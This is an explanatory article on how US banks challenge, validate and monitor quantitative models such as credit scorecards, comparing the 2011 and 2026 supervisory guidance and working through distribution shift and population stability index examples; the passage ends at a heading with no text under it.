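# Effective challenge and ongoing monitoring in bank model risk management

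## Bank models and the US guidance of 2011 and 2026

Model risk management is how banks check the quantitative models they rely on and limit the damage when a model is wrong. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value securities, to estimate trading losses and to work out how much capital they need. Three US federal agencies supervise banks' model risk management: the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau that oversees national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks.

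The agencies' advice relies heavily on two practices, effective challenge and ongoing monitoring. Effective challenge is critical analysis of a model by objective, competent people with enough influence to get it changed. Ongoing monitoring means checking repeatedly, once a model is in use, that it still works as products, customers and markets change. Both depend on people noticing when a model no longer matches real conditions, and on someone acting when they do.

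### A scorecard for personal loans

A model, as bank supervisors use the word, turns input data into quantitative estimates. A credit scorecard is one of the simplest. To build one for personal loans, a bank's analysts take several years of past loans, note which borrowers defaulted within twelve months, and fit a statistical formula that relates default to what the bank knew at the time of application, such as income, years in the job, existing debts and missed payments. They then convert the formula into points, which add up to a score for each applicant. Each score corresponds to a probability of default.

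Suppose a score of 600 means odds of 20 to 1 that the borrower will repay, and every further 40 points double those odds. For a score s,

probability of default = 1 / (1 + 20 × 2^((s − 600)/40))

The probability of default is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, at a credit score of 600 and 1 in 41, or 2.4%, at 640. The bank earns $500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $10,000 on a default, so it breaks even at repayment odds of 20 to 1 and sets its cutoff at 600. Of 10,000 applicants in a year, 6,000 reach the cutoff and get a loan. Their average predicted default rate is 2%, so the bank expects 120 defaults and a profit of $1.74 million.

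A scorecard can rank applicants correctly by risk and still misjudge how many will default. Banks have come to want both accurate rankings and accurate default predictions. The OCC (2006) wrote in a workshop guide that banks had long used automated models to judge applicants and were increasingly using them to measure the credit risk of whole portfolios. In its view, this wider use made model errors more serious.

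Supervisors divide any model into three components, a scheme that goes back at least to the OCC's *Model Validation* (2000). The input component delivers data and assumptions (here, the application form and the credit record). The processing component turns them into estimates (the points and the formula). The reporting component presents the estimates in a form managers can use, such as a monthly table of approvals and expected defaults. An error in any component can make the result worthless, so the OCC wanted banks to check all three.

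### Model risk and distribution shift

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model ..." and gives two main reasons why it arises.

The first reason is error, which means the model gives inaccurate results for its intended purpose. An analyst at the imaginary bank might enter monthly incomes where the formula calls for yearly ones, or fit the formula to past borrowers who are very different from the bank's customers. The second reason is misuse, which can make even a sound model dangerous. The bank might apply its personal-loan scorecard to small businesses, or read the 2% as a forecast of defaults in a deep recession.

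The agencies also counted it as misuse when a model runs outside the environment its builders had in mind, even if the bank has not changed how it uses the model. This can happen when market conditions or customer behavior change.

Statisticians call such a change distribution shift, which means that people use a model in conditions different from those in which it was built. It has two kinds, and the scorecard shows why the difference between them matters.

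In one kind, the inputs change. The bank starts taking applications through a price-comparison website, and the new applicants have lower scores on average. People with any given score still default as often as before. The bank again approves 6,000 loans, but more of the borrowers are now just above the cutoff, and the average predicted default rate rises from 2% to 3%. The bank expects 180 defaults and gets about 180, so it can explain why it earns less. The danger is with applicants of a kind that hardly appeared in the old data, such as people who have never borrowed, because the formula's predictions for them are little better than guesses.

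In the other kind, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. Several large local employers close. Applicants look the same on paper and their scores are distributed as before, but the odds of repayment halve at every score. A score of 600 now means odds of 10 to 1. The predicted default rate stays at 2% while the true rate rises to nearly 4%, so the bank has about 235 defaults instead of the 120 it expected, and its profit falls to roughly $0.5 million. The break-even score rises to 640, so the bank now loses money on average on the loans it makes to people who score between 600 and 640.

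The evidence of this is in the defaults, which occur over the following year. The application forms would not show it, and neither would a test of ranking, because riskier applicants still have lower scores than safer ones.

Homeowners tend to pay off mortgages early when interest rates fall, and banks must assume how strongly they will respond. The strength of that response changes over time. The OCC's 2000 bulletin recommended comparing the assumed rates of early repayment with actual ones every month. If customers responded more strongly than projected for several months in a row, the assumption was systematically too optimistic.

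### From a bulletin on validation to guidance on everything

The OCC issued guidance for examiners on credit scoring models in 1997. It extended its guidance to models of every kind in a bulletin of May 2000, because it had seen several banks rely on wrong estimates of prices or exposures, or read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences for their profits and reputations. Many more had escaped large losses only by luck. The bulletin called for validation, which meant independent review of a model's logic, comparison with other models, and comparison of its predictions with later events. It described using unvalidated models to manage a bank's risks as "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice". The agencies can take enforcement action against a bank for unsafe or unsound practices.

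On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued guidance that is usually called SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's name for it. It replaced the OCC's bulletin of 2000 (OCC, 2011) and extended the subject from validation to the whole life of a model, including how a bank develops, uses and governs it. The guidance applied to every bank the two agencies supervised, though they accepted that a community bank with a few simple models could do far less than a large bank. The FDIC adopted the same text in June 2017 with technical changes. A footnote in its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* exempted banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

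In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it can take effect. The Federal Reserve answered that its supervisory letters were not binding. The GAO agreed in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) but held that SR 11-7 was still a rule, because the Act also covers nonbinding guidance and the letter had a substantial effect on how banks ran their business. The Federal Reserve had never sent the letter to Congress.

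### How the parts fit together

The 2011 guidance divides the work among several groups, most of which check another group's work. The scorecard's developers document its purpose, justify their data and method, and test how it behaves, including under conditions outside the ordinary range. The lending division that uses the scorecard owns it and is accountable for its performance.

Before the bank puts the scorecard to use, people who neither built it nor stand to gain from its approval validate it. Validation, as the FDIC set it out, has three core elements:

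- evaluation of conceptual soundness, which means reviewing the design, the data and the evidence behind them;
- ongoing monitoring, which begins when the model enters use and includes comparison with other models;
- outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened.

Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis in which the bank compares forecasts with actual results from a period that its developers did not use to build the model. For the scorecard, the bank compares the predicted 120 defaults with the actual number a year later.

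Validation is meant to continue for as long as the model is in use. The agencies called it an important check in good times, when loss estimates can become too optimistic and recent data may contain little stress. They also saw that it could come too late, because if a bank's credit models do not promptly reflect a change in its lending standards, the bank can make costly decisions before the models' performance visibly declines.

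Validators work within a system of governance in which risk-control staff pass on validation findings and should have the authority to restrict a model's use. Senior managers run the system and report to the board of directors on significant model risk, including the risk that several models share an assumption and fail together. The bank keeps an inventory of its models. Internal audit judges whether the rest of the system works by checking whether validations happen on time, the inventory is complete, and the validators have the right incentives to find and report faults.

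Finally, supervisors send examiners to the bank to review its practices. Until 2026, OCC examiners worked from the agency's handbook, *Model Risk Management*, which followed the 2011 guidance. Examiners can press a bank to act where its own managers have not, and the main issue in 2026 was how hard they could press.

### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 21-page guidance of 2011 with a 12-page text. The same day, the OCC withdrew its examiners' handbook and its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new guidance keeps the main headings of development and use, validation and monitoring, and governance. It also keeps effective challenge, though in fewer words, and drops the passage on staff who override a model's output. Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope.

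The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model more narrowly than the 2011 guidance did. The 2011 definition covered any quantitative method that applied "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into estimates. The 2026 definition requires the method to be "complex" and drops mathematical theories from the list. The agencies now expressly exclude simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In 2011 they had singled out home-made spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk.

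The scorecard is most likely still a model because its points come from a statistical formula, although a bank could dispute whether it is complex. A table of points that a loan officer drew up from experience would probably not count as a model. The 2026 guidance also limits model risk to adverse financial consequences, whereas the 2011 text included damage to a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve had already announced in June 2025 that its examiners would stop considering reputational risk.

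The 2026 guidance gives more weight to a bank's size than the 2011 guidance did. The agencies expect it to be "most relevant" to organizations with over $30 billion in total assets, but say it may also be relevant to smaller ones with many complex models or with business beyond ordinary community banking. This is less than an exemption for smaller banks, and the agencies describe it differently. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance applies to all community banks within those limits, while the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says it generally does not apply to the models of smaller banks without significant exposure to model risk. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) traces the $30 billion figure to the OCC's practice of treating banks below that size as community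 banks.

Several specific expectations also went or became looser:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | Every model at least once a year | No set interval |
| Use before full validation | Where data or other limits prevent validation, with the gap disclosed and other controls in place | Also for an urgent business need, with users informed and suitable controls |
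| Minor models | Simpler approach for banks where models matter little | Bank may class a model as immaterial, then only list it and monitor it |
| Board of directors | Board or its delegates approve policies and review them yearly | No specific duties |
| Internal audit | Assesses the whole framework and reports to the board | Evaluates practices where the bank gives it a role |
| Vendor models | Contingency plan in case the vendor withdraws | No mention of such a plan |

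The 2011 guidance was formally nonbinding, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, but it never acknowledged this and referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations". A bank that fell short could not be sure how an examiner would judge it. The 2026 guidance contains no enforceable standards and states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's covering letter says that non-compliance *alone* will not. The FDIC's wording fits better with a footnote to the agencies' joint statement, in which they reserve the right to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk".

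So supervisors cannot act against a bank for departing from the guidance, but they can if it manages its models so badly that the result is unsafe or unsound. How much power the footnote preserves depends on the meaning of "unsafe or unsound," which the OCC and the FDIC narrowed four months later in a joint rule, issued on August 27, 2026 and in force since November 2. The rule covers practices that depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and that, if continued, are likely to materially harm a bank's financial condition or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). A practice can also qualify because of harm it has already caused. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that this is the first binding definition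 of the term. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

The scorecard example shows how much the standard has changed. After the employers closed, the bank's yearly profit on these loans fell about $1.2 million short of its forecast, and only part of that shortfall came from lending to people an up-to-date scorecard would have rejected. Even the whole shortfall is only 0.004% of the bank's $30 billion in assets, so an examiner would struggle to call it material harm, even if nobody had validated the scorecard. In 2000 the OCC regarded a lack of validation as potentially unsafe in itself. A failure in a model that governs a bank's whole mortgage book could still meet the new test, but by then the losses might be imminent. The OCC (2026) also announced that examiners would put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process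 and documentation, which make up much of model risk management.

### The agencies' reasons and the objections

The agencies attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modeling. They wanted banks to match their effort to the risk, and the OCC (2026) spoke of reducing "unnecessary burden". Neither the guidance nor the OCC's bulletin quantifies that burden, but there are signs that it was real. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some banks or examiners had read it that way. Reviewing every model yearly takes skilled people away from the models that could do serious damage.

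The American Bankers Association welcomed the change. A critic writing in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agreed that the old framework suited newer AI systems badly, but objected that the agencies had removed it for those systems without replacing it. The critic predicted that examiners would keep asking banks how they challenge and monitor their systems, on general grounds of safety and soundness. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argued that banks still have a duty to manage the risk. Examiners may well keep asking, but since the new rule took effect in November, those at the OCC and the FDIC have had less basis for acting when a bank's answer is poor.

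That higher bar has drawn political opposition. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator was concerned that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

For the large banks still in scope, the effect may be smaller than either side suggests, at least at first, because they already have validation teams, inventories and policies. *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, from the industry association ProSight, stresses that when banks have more room to tailor their programs, it matters more that they can explain and defend their choices. A bank that stops reviewing its scorecard every year should be able to give a reason. Under the 2011 guidance, an examiner could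 object to the missing review itself, before anyone knew whether the scorecard had failed.

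## How independent reviewers challenge a model

Under the 2011 guidance, reviewers needed an incentive to find a model's faults, the competence to find them, and enough influence to get the model changed. A reviewer who lacks any of these can complete every step of a review without having any effect on the model.

### Incentives, competence and influence

The agencies expected incentives to challenge models to be stronger where reviewers work apart from developers, and where pay, performance evaluations and the bank's culture reward critical review. Separation alone is not enough, because a reviewer in another department whose bonus depends on clearing models by their launch dates has much the same reason to approve them as the developer. In the text the FDIC adopted, independence is "not an end in itself", and banks are to judge it by what reviewers do. Developers could do some of the validation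 work, as long as an independent person examined it critically and did additional validation.

Competence meant knowledge of the business as well as technical skill. A statistician who has never worked in consumer lending might check all of a scorecard's arithmetic but not think to ask whether applicants overstate their incomes. Influence came from explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate findings, the rank of the person the reviewers reported to, and senior managers' support. As evidence of influence, the agencies suggested a record of cases in which validation had led a bank to change a model or how it used one.

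The 2026 definition is close to the old one. Its criteria are appropriate expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing and influence to effect change. But independence has replaced incentives, and the guidance no longer includes the passages on pay, performance evaluation and culture, or the statement that control staff should have authority to restrict a model's use. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still mention conflicts of interest between developers and validators, as something for banks to address when they assign responsibilities.

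They also state that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The 2011 text already gave more weight to conduct than to reporting lines, but most banks have relied on structure. In a survey done before the 2026 guidance, ProSight (2026) found that 89% of institutions secured independence by having model risk staff report to a separate control group. The new wording helps a bank with few specialists, which can ask a developer from another team to do a thorough review. But outsiders can check a reporting line in minutes, whereas they have to read the reviews to judge rigor.

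### Reviewing the scorecard

Suppose the imaginary bank's developers submit their personal-loan scorecard for approval. They hand over a statement of its purpose, the loan data, the code, their reasons for each design choice and the results of their own tests.

The reviewers start with the data. They look for missing incomes and impossible values, and compare a sample of records with an outside source. They also check which people the data leaves out. The bank knows whether its past borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, so the scorecard may be unreliable for the kinds of applicants the bank used to turn away.

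Next, reviewers try to reproduce the model. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes how validators rebuild a model on different samples of the data to see whether the results hold. If a credit score gives 10 points for a long spell in the same job when built on one sample and 60 when built on another, the formula is probably fitting noise.

Reviewers then question the model's assumptions. Suppose a credit model's developers counted a loan as good if the borrower did not default within twelve months. A loan whose borrower stopped paying in the fourteenth month would still count as good. That may be reasonable for a one-year loan but not for a five-year one. The developers should have evidence for choosing twelve months, and the reviewers should test how much the scores change with a different period.

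In sensitivity tests, reviewers change the inputs slightly and check that the output moves by a sensible amount. For example, if the scorecard awards 40 points for a full year in the job and none for less, an applicant with eleven months might score 600 and an otherwise identical one with twelve months 640. The predicted default rate would then fall from 4.8% to 2.4% because of a few weeks, and the reviewers would ask for the points to rise in smaller steps. They also change several inputs together, which can expose unintended interactions, and try extreme values, such as an applicant with no income or with debts of ten times income.

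A model can predict the total number of defaults correctly and still be wrong about particular groups, so Sudjianto and Zhang recommend breaking its errors down by segment. Say that 600 of the 6,000 approved borrowers have short credit histories. The scorecard predicts 18 defaults among them and 102 among the rest, but in the test data the figures are 36 and 84. The total is 120 either way, but the bank expects to earn $185 on each loan to borrowers with short histories and instead loses $130 on each.

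The reviewers also build a benchmark, which is a second model that predicts the same outcome. It might be a simple formula using only a credit bureau's score and the applicant's debts, or a more complex machine-learning model. If the simple formula predicts as well as the scorecard, the scorecard's extra inputs add little. If the complex model predicts much better, the scorecard is missing something. The most useful cases are often applicants whom one model accepts and the other rejects, because the reviewers can look at their files. An older Risk.net report, *Banks tout machine learning amid regulatory concerns*, describes banks using machine learning to build such benchmarks and cutting the time and staff needed for validation.

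A benchmark is only another prediction, however, and the 2011 guidance warned that close agreement could give a bank false comfort. Two models fitted to the same calm years will probably miss the same recession. A better score on past data can mislead too. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, the statistician David Hand compared a decision-tree model with a simpler linear one on consumer credit data. The tree did better at first, but its lead shrank as the customer population changed.

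Finally, the reviewers grade their findings by severity and write a report that managers without statistical training can follow. The error on short credit histories is serious because the bank would lose money on a whole class of loans. The jump at one year in the job is less serious, and the developers can fix it later. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it resolves them. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. The reviewers might therefore approve the scorecard for most applicants, send those with short histories to a loan officer, and forbid its use for small businesses.

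The 2026 text mentions adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model that performs badly, but not rejecting it. Stopping a model is harder once a business relies on it. Only 40% of ProSight's respondents said their institutions would pause a model if a periodic review found a severe enough problem.

### What tests before use can show about changed conditions

Developers often set aside a random share of their loans and test the scorecard on those. This shows whether the scorecard fits other borrowers from the same years. An out-of-time test is harder to pass because the developers fit the scorecard on earlier years and test it on a later one.

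The difference can be large. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) reports such a test of a neural network that detects fraud. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fraudulent case above a random legitimate one, fell from 0.92 to 0.86, so the share of these pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from about 8% to 14%.

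AUC measures only ranking, so reviewers also need to count defaults in each score band. Suppose the bank made 1,000 loans in the later year to borrowers who score between 600 and 640, and the scorecard predicts 35 defaults. If the prediction is right, the count should fall between 24 and 46 about 95% of the time. If the odds of repayment had halved by then, about 67 borrowers would default. The range assumes that borrowers default independently, which is untrue when one factory closure puts many of them out of work, so a count slightly above 46 is weaker evidence that the scorecard is wrong than the range suggests.

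Comparing defaults at the same score matters because the overall default rate can fall even when borrowers at a given score become riskier. After the 2008 financial crisis, US mortgage lenders turned away riskier applicants, and raw default rates fell. Yet *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) found that borrowers with the same characteristics had become more likely to default. For one group, a model built on pre-crisis loans predicted a default rate of 2.4%, which was too low for 2010. A reviewer who looked only at the falling overall rate would have concluded that the old model was too cautious.

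Even the most recent data available to a scorecard's developers is more than a year old by the time the model is in use, because they must wait twelve months to learn whether a loan defaulted and then spend more months preparing data, building the model and installing it. A *Comment* on Hand's paper, written from the perspective of credit scoring practice, argues that much of a practitioner's value lies in anticipating shifts in the data and designing models that are not very sensitive to them. Reviewers can therefore ask developers which inputs depend on the bank's own procedures, which the bank could change at any time.

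Reviewers use stress tests to examine conditions outside the historical data. Using the profit and loss figures from the scorecard example, they can calculate that the bank loses money on the year's 6,000 loans if more than 285 borrowers default, about 2.4 times the forecast. Managers can see from this how much error the bank can absorb, but not how likely such an error is, because the reviewers chose the scenario themselves.

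Reviewers can also put the model's limits in writing. For example, they might note in the approval that the developers built the scorecard from loans made while local unemployment was between 3% and 6%, and that nobody has tested it outside that range. The staff who monitor the scorecard later then know to watch for unemployment leaving that range.

Testing a model on past data cannot show whether people will later change the relationships it relies on, perhaps because of the model itself. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied securitized subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. Lenders had made these loans to riskier borrowers and sold them to investors, who judged them by characteristics that lenders reported, such as credit scores. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had more reason to lend to borrowers who looked good on those characteristics,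 even if something unreported made them a worse risk.

The scorecard could fail in the same way. Suppose that 90% of past borrowers with a score of 600 had secure jobs and a default rate of 3%, while the other 10% had insecure jobs and a default rate of 21%. The scorecard has no data on job security, so it learns the average:

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 21% = 4.8%

The share of insecure jobs was low because loan officers used to telephone employers. The bank now starts paying outside brokers for every approved loan, and the brokers do not telephone anyone. The insecure share rises to 30%:

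0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 21% = 8.4%

Neither kind of borrower has become riskier, and every application looks normal, but the scorecard still predicts 4.8%. An out-of-time test on loans from before the brokers arrived would not have revealed the problem, since a model can pass every statistical test because of conditions that are about to end. A reviewer could have foreseen the problem only by asking who would supply the applications and what they would gain from a careless check, which is a strong argument for reviewers who know the lending business.

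### Why model users make unreliable critics

The people who use a model every day often notice its faults first. In 2011 the agencies valued users' questions but told banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well, because users care mainly about the parts of a model that affect their own results or pay. Users may also keep quiet if a correction would be costly or would hurt their business.

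The agencies called user challenge "asymmetric". If the scorecard is too strict, the lending division loses customers to other banks, and its managers will complain. If it is too lenient, the managers make more loans, meet their targets and have no reason to object until borrowers default. They may even take the early profits as proof that the model works. Developers therefore hear mostly about errors that make the scorecard too strict. A bank that corrected its scorecard only in response to complaints would make it steadily more lenient, even if every complaint were justified.

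The 2026 guidance omits these warnings. It describes user feedback as a source of business insight and notes that managers may question unexpected outcomes. But people who profit from an error may not find the outcome unexpected, so they may not question it.

### Models bought from vendors

Many banks buy models from vendors, who may withhold the code and data as trade secrets. The 2011 guidance held banks responsible for validating these models too. Banks were to obtain the vendor's test results and a statement of the model's limitations, and to rely more on sensitivity tests and benchmarks when they could not examine the code or data.

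The reviewers could still do much of the scorecard review. They can submit invented applicants, change one input at a time and record how the score changes. They can also run the bank's past borrowers through the model and compare its predictions with what happened. But they cannot learn from these tests whose loans the vendor used to build the model, so they cannot tell which of the bank's applicants are unlike anyone in the original data.

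Vendors seldom provide the missing information. Only 2% of ProSight's respondents said vendors explain the hidden parts of their models very well or extremely well. In an earlier survey of 100 senior risk leaders, RMA (2024), a bankers' association, found that 70% considered vendors' documentation of assumptions and limitations deficient. Reviewers need that information to judge how a model will behave in new conditions. About 65% of respondents compensated by comparing the model with others, consulting published research, monitoring it more closely or restricting its use.

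Reviewers have the least influence over vendor models. In the ProSight survey, 54% of institutions said they would record a validation finding if a vendor failed to meet their standards, and 14% said they would stop using the vendor. However, 96% said they had not dropped any vendor over model risk failings in the past three years, which ProSight attributes to the cost of building models in-house. Reviewers can still limit how their bank uses a vendor's model, but they have little power to get the vendor to improve it.

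### Staffing and the complaint about paperwork

Banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models and wanted 18 more, according to RMA. An earlier RMA survey of 53 institutions found a median of two developers for every validator. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025), which covered 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, found that only 40% had dedicated model risk staff with the expertise to validate models that detect financial crime.

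Heads of risk have an incentive to report that they need more staff, so these figures may overstate the shortage. But the workload is heavy at some banks. *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), Risk.net's study of 44 banks, found that one large US bank had at least 2,500 models and that model risk teams were taking on more AI work without more resources. Regulators have sometimes added to the pressure. *Model validators squeezed by stress test deadlines*, an older Risk.net report, described how the timetable for official stress tests kept banks from validating their scenario models properly. Software may relieve some of the load. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) reports that developers are already building AI agents for model risk work.

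There is less evidence on whether reviews are thorough. Almost 90% of the banks in RMA's 2024 survey had found problems through their periodic reviews, but most said this happened less than half the time, and about a third had never escalated a review to a full validation. Sound models would produce that pattern, but so would cursory reviews. A bank could tell the two apart by planting known errors in a model before sending it for review.

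Banks complained that too much of this effort went into routine work. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the 2011 guidance drove heavy spending on validation cycles, documentation and organizational structures. Banks told Risk.net, in *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, that they were using scarce staff to validate models of limited importance. In April 2025 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, called for the guidance to be repealed.

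Senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed with the lobby group and wanted consistent supervision, as Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. The old guidance had also allowed banks to do less for minor models, and about 30% of ProSight's respondents did not validate their lowest-risk models under it. PwC's *Model risk guidance, private fund reporting and more* (2026) attributes much of the rigidity to examiners, whose feedback tended to reinforce fixed cycles and uniform documents. Some of the paperwork is essential, because a reviewer cannot reproduce a scorecard if its developers kept no record of their choices.

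The executives had another reason to want examiners involved. *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, a Risk.net commentary based on conversations with people in the field, reports that warnings from model risk teams rarely lead to urgent action unless regulators step in. It also describes managers pressing reviewers until a result looks more acceptable. The accounts are anonymous and come from people with a stake in the matter, some of whom named banks where senior managers take challenge seriously. If the accounts are broadly right, reviewers at many banks had influence partly because examiners were involved. Reviewing fewer minor models would save those reviewers time but would not make managers act on their findings.

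## How banks monitor models for changed conditions

Reviewers approve a scorecard based on evidence from past loans. Once it is in use, the bank also gathers evidence from current loans. Staff can check incoming data the same day and see within a month whether borrowers' scores have shifted. Early missed payments take three months or more to become informative. The most useful evidence, a comparison of predicted and actual defaults, takes at least a year.

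### What the agencies ask for

Under the 2011 text, as the FDIC adopted it, banks were to monitor each model as often as suited the model, the data and the risk. Monitoring included process verification (checking that the data, code and reports work as designed) and benchmarking against other data or models. The agencies also wanted banks to repeat many of the developers' tests, to watch for conditions nearing the limits within which a model works, and to analyze staff overrides, since frequent overrides suggest that the model is missing something. In the yearly review of each model, banks were also to consider whether the existing checks were enough.

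The 2026 text covers monitoring in two paragraphs. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe it as evaluating whether a model performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets may have changed. How often a bank does this depends on the type of model, the arrival of new data or methods, and the model's importance. The agencies set no minimum interval and do not mention process verification. They mention benchmarking only as a way to examine a model's design.

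Under the 2011 guidance, adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model "is warranted" if outcomes consistently fall outside the bank's own thresholds. The 2026 guidance also softened this to "may be warranted", and the response to a deteriorating model depends on the bank's policy.

The case for dropping the annual review interval is reasonable. A year is far too long between reviews of a model that detects card fraud, while a scorecard that predicts outcomes over twelve months gains only one new year of results in that time. But a fixed date meant that someone looked at the models nobody was worried about, where changed conditions can easily go unnoticed.

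### Data feeds

Faults in the incoming data are the quickest to find. For example, a credit bureau that used to leave a blank when it had no record of an applicant's payments might start sending a zero, which the scorecard treats as a clean history and rewards with extra points. If staff receive a daily report of the number of blanks, the average and the extreme values for each input, they will see the share of applicants with no missed payments jump overnight and can call the bureau. The 2011 text also called for controls on the code, so that only approved people can change it and every change is logged.

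Other changes are harder to spot because every value is correct. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scorecard that treats more than two credit inquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and looks up everybody's record for a marketing campaign. Each person now has one more inquiry, so some people exceed two and lose points, although they are as likely to repay as before. A check for errors would not catch this, so someone has to ask why inquiries rose.

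### Shifts in borrowers' scores

To measure whether its customers have changed, a bank usually calculates the population stability index. Analysts divide the scores into bands and compare the share of people in each band today (a) with the share when developers built the model (e):

index = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Suppose the developers of the personal-loan scorecard chose five bands with 20% of approved borrowers in each. A year later the bank has more borrowers with low scores.

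| Score band | Share at development | Current share | Contribution to index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

No band's contribution can be negative, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign, so a rise in one band never cancels a fall in another. For the same reason, the index doesn't show whether borrowers have become safer or riskier. If the highest band had grown to 30% and the lowest had shrunk to 10%, the total would still be 0.135, although the borrowers would have become safer.

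Banks customarily take no action when the population stability index is below 0.10, investigate when it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model when it is above 0.25. A result of 0.135 therefore calls for an investigation. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace both the index and these thresholds to a 1994 textbook by Edward Lewis, who did not tie the thresholds to any particular size of shift or allow for chance. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, noted that banks use the thresholds without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

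Chance matters a great deal in small portfolios. Even when nothing has changed, a random sample never matches the original shares exactly, and the index averages roughly

(number of bands − 1) / number of borrowers

With ten bands and 50 borrowers, that average is 0.18, which is in the range that warrants investigation. In simulations with no shift, Potgieter and colleagues found that the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of such samples. Some loan portfolios at large South African banks have fewer than 100 borrowers. For 10,000 borrowers in five bands, the average is 0.0004, so chance could not plausibly produce 0.135.

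Their simulations also included a moderate real shift, with a true index of 0.1. With 500 borrowers and ten bands, the measured index reached 0.25 only 0.03% of the time, which they count as a failure to detect the shift. That criticism is a little unfair, because the index should come out near 0.1 when the true value is 0.1. The stronger criticism is that nobody has shown why a shift of 0.25 should matter and one of 0.1 should not.

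An ordinary significance test does not solve the problem, because in a large sample it detects trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider a scorecard built on 100,000 customers, half of them men. If men later make up 50.5% of another 100,000 customers, a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, even though the change is too small to justify rebuilding the scorecard.

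Potgieter and colleagues propose that a bank first decide how large a shift it can tolerate, such as five percentage points in any band, and then test whether the actual shift exceeds it. They show that if default rates within the bands stay the same, the portfolio's predicted default rate can change by at most the tolerance multiplied by the sum of the bands' default rates. Suppose those rates are 0.4%, 1.0%, 1.8%, 2.8% and 4.0%, which add up to 10%. A tolerance of five points then limits the change to 0.5 points. In the table above, two bands have moved by ten points and the predicted default rate has risen from 2.0% to 2.45%, a figure that is more useful to a manager than 0.135.

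Frequent checks produce more false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census-style income data with 14 variables. Each day's cases were drawn from the original data, so any alarm was false. With an alarm level of 0.2, the stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases, and on fewer than two with 200. These were not loan data, but the alarms came from the small samples, so a bank with few applicants would have the same problem. It could pool a month's applications instead of testing them daily. Another detector in the experiment raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly every shift that Singh introduced, so a lack of alarms does not prove that a detector works.

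Even a perfectly measured index covers only the mix of borrowers. The mix changed when the bank began to take applications through a price-comparison website, but the scorecard's predictions remained accurate. When local employers closed, the predictions were badly wrong, but the index would have been close to zero because the scores stayed the same. Analysts following the usual thresholds would have investigated the first change, which was harmless, and done nothing about the second, which was costly.

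### Early missed payments

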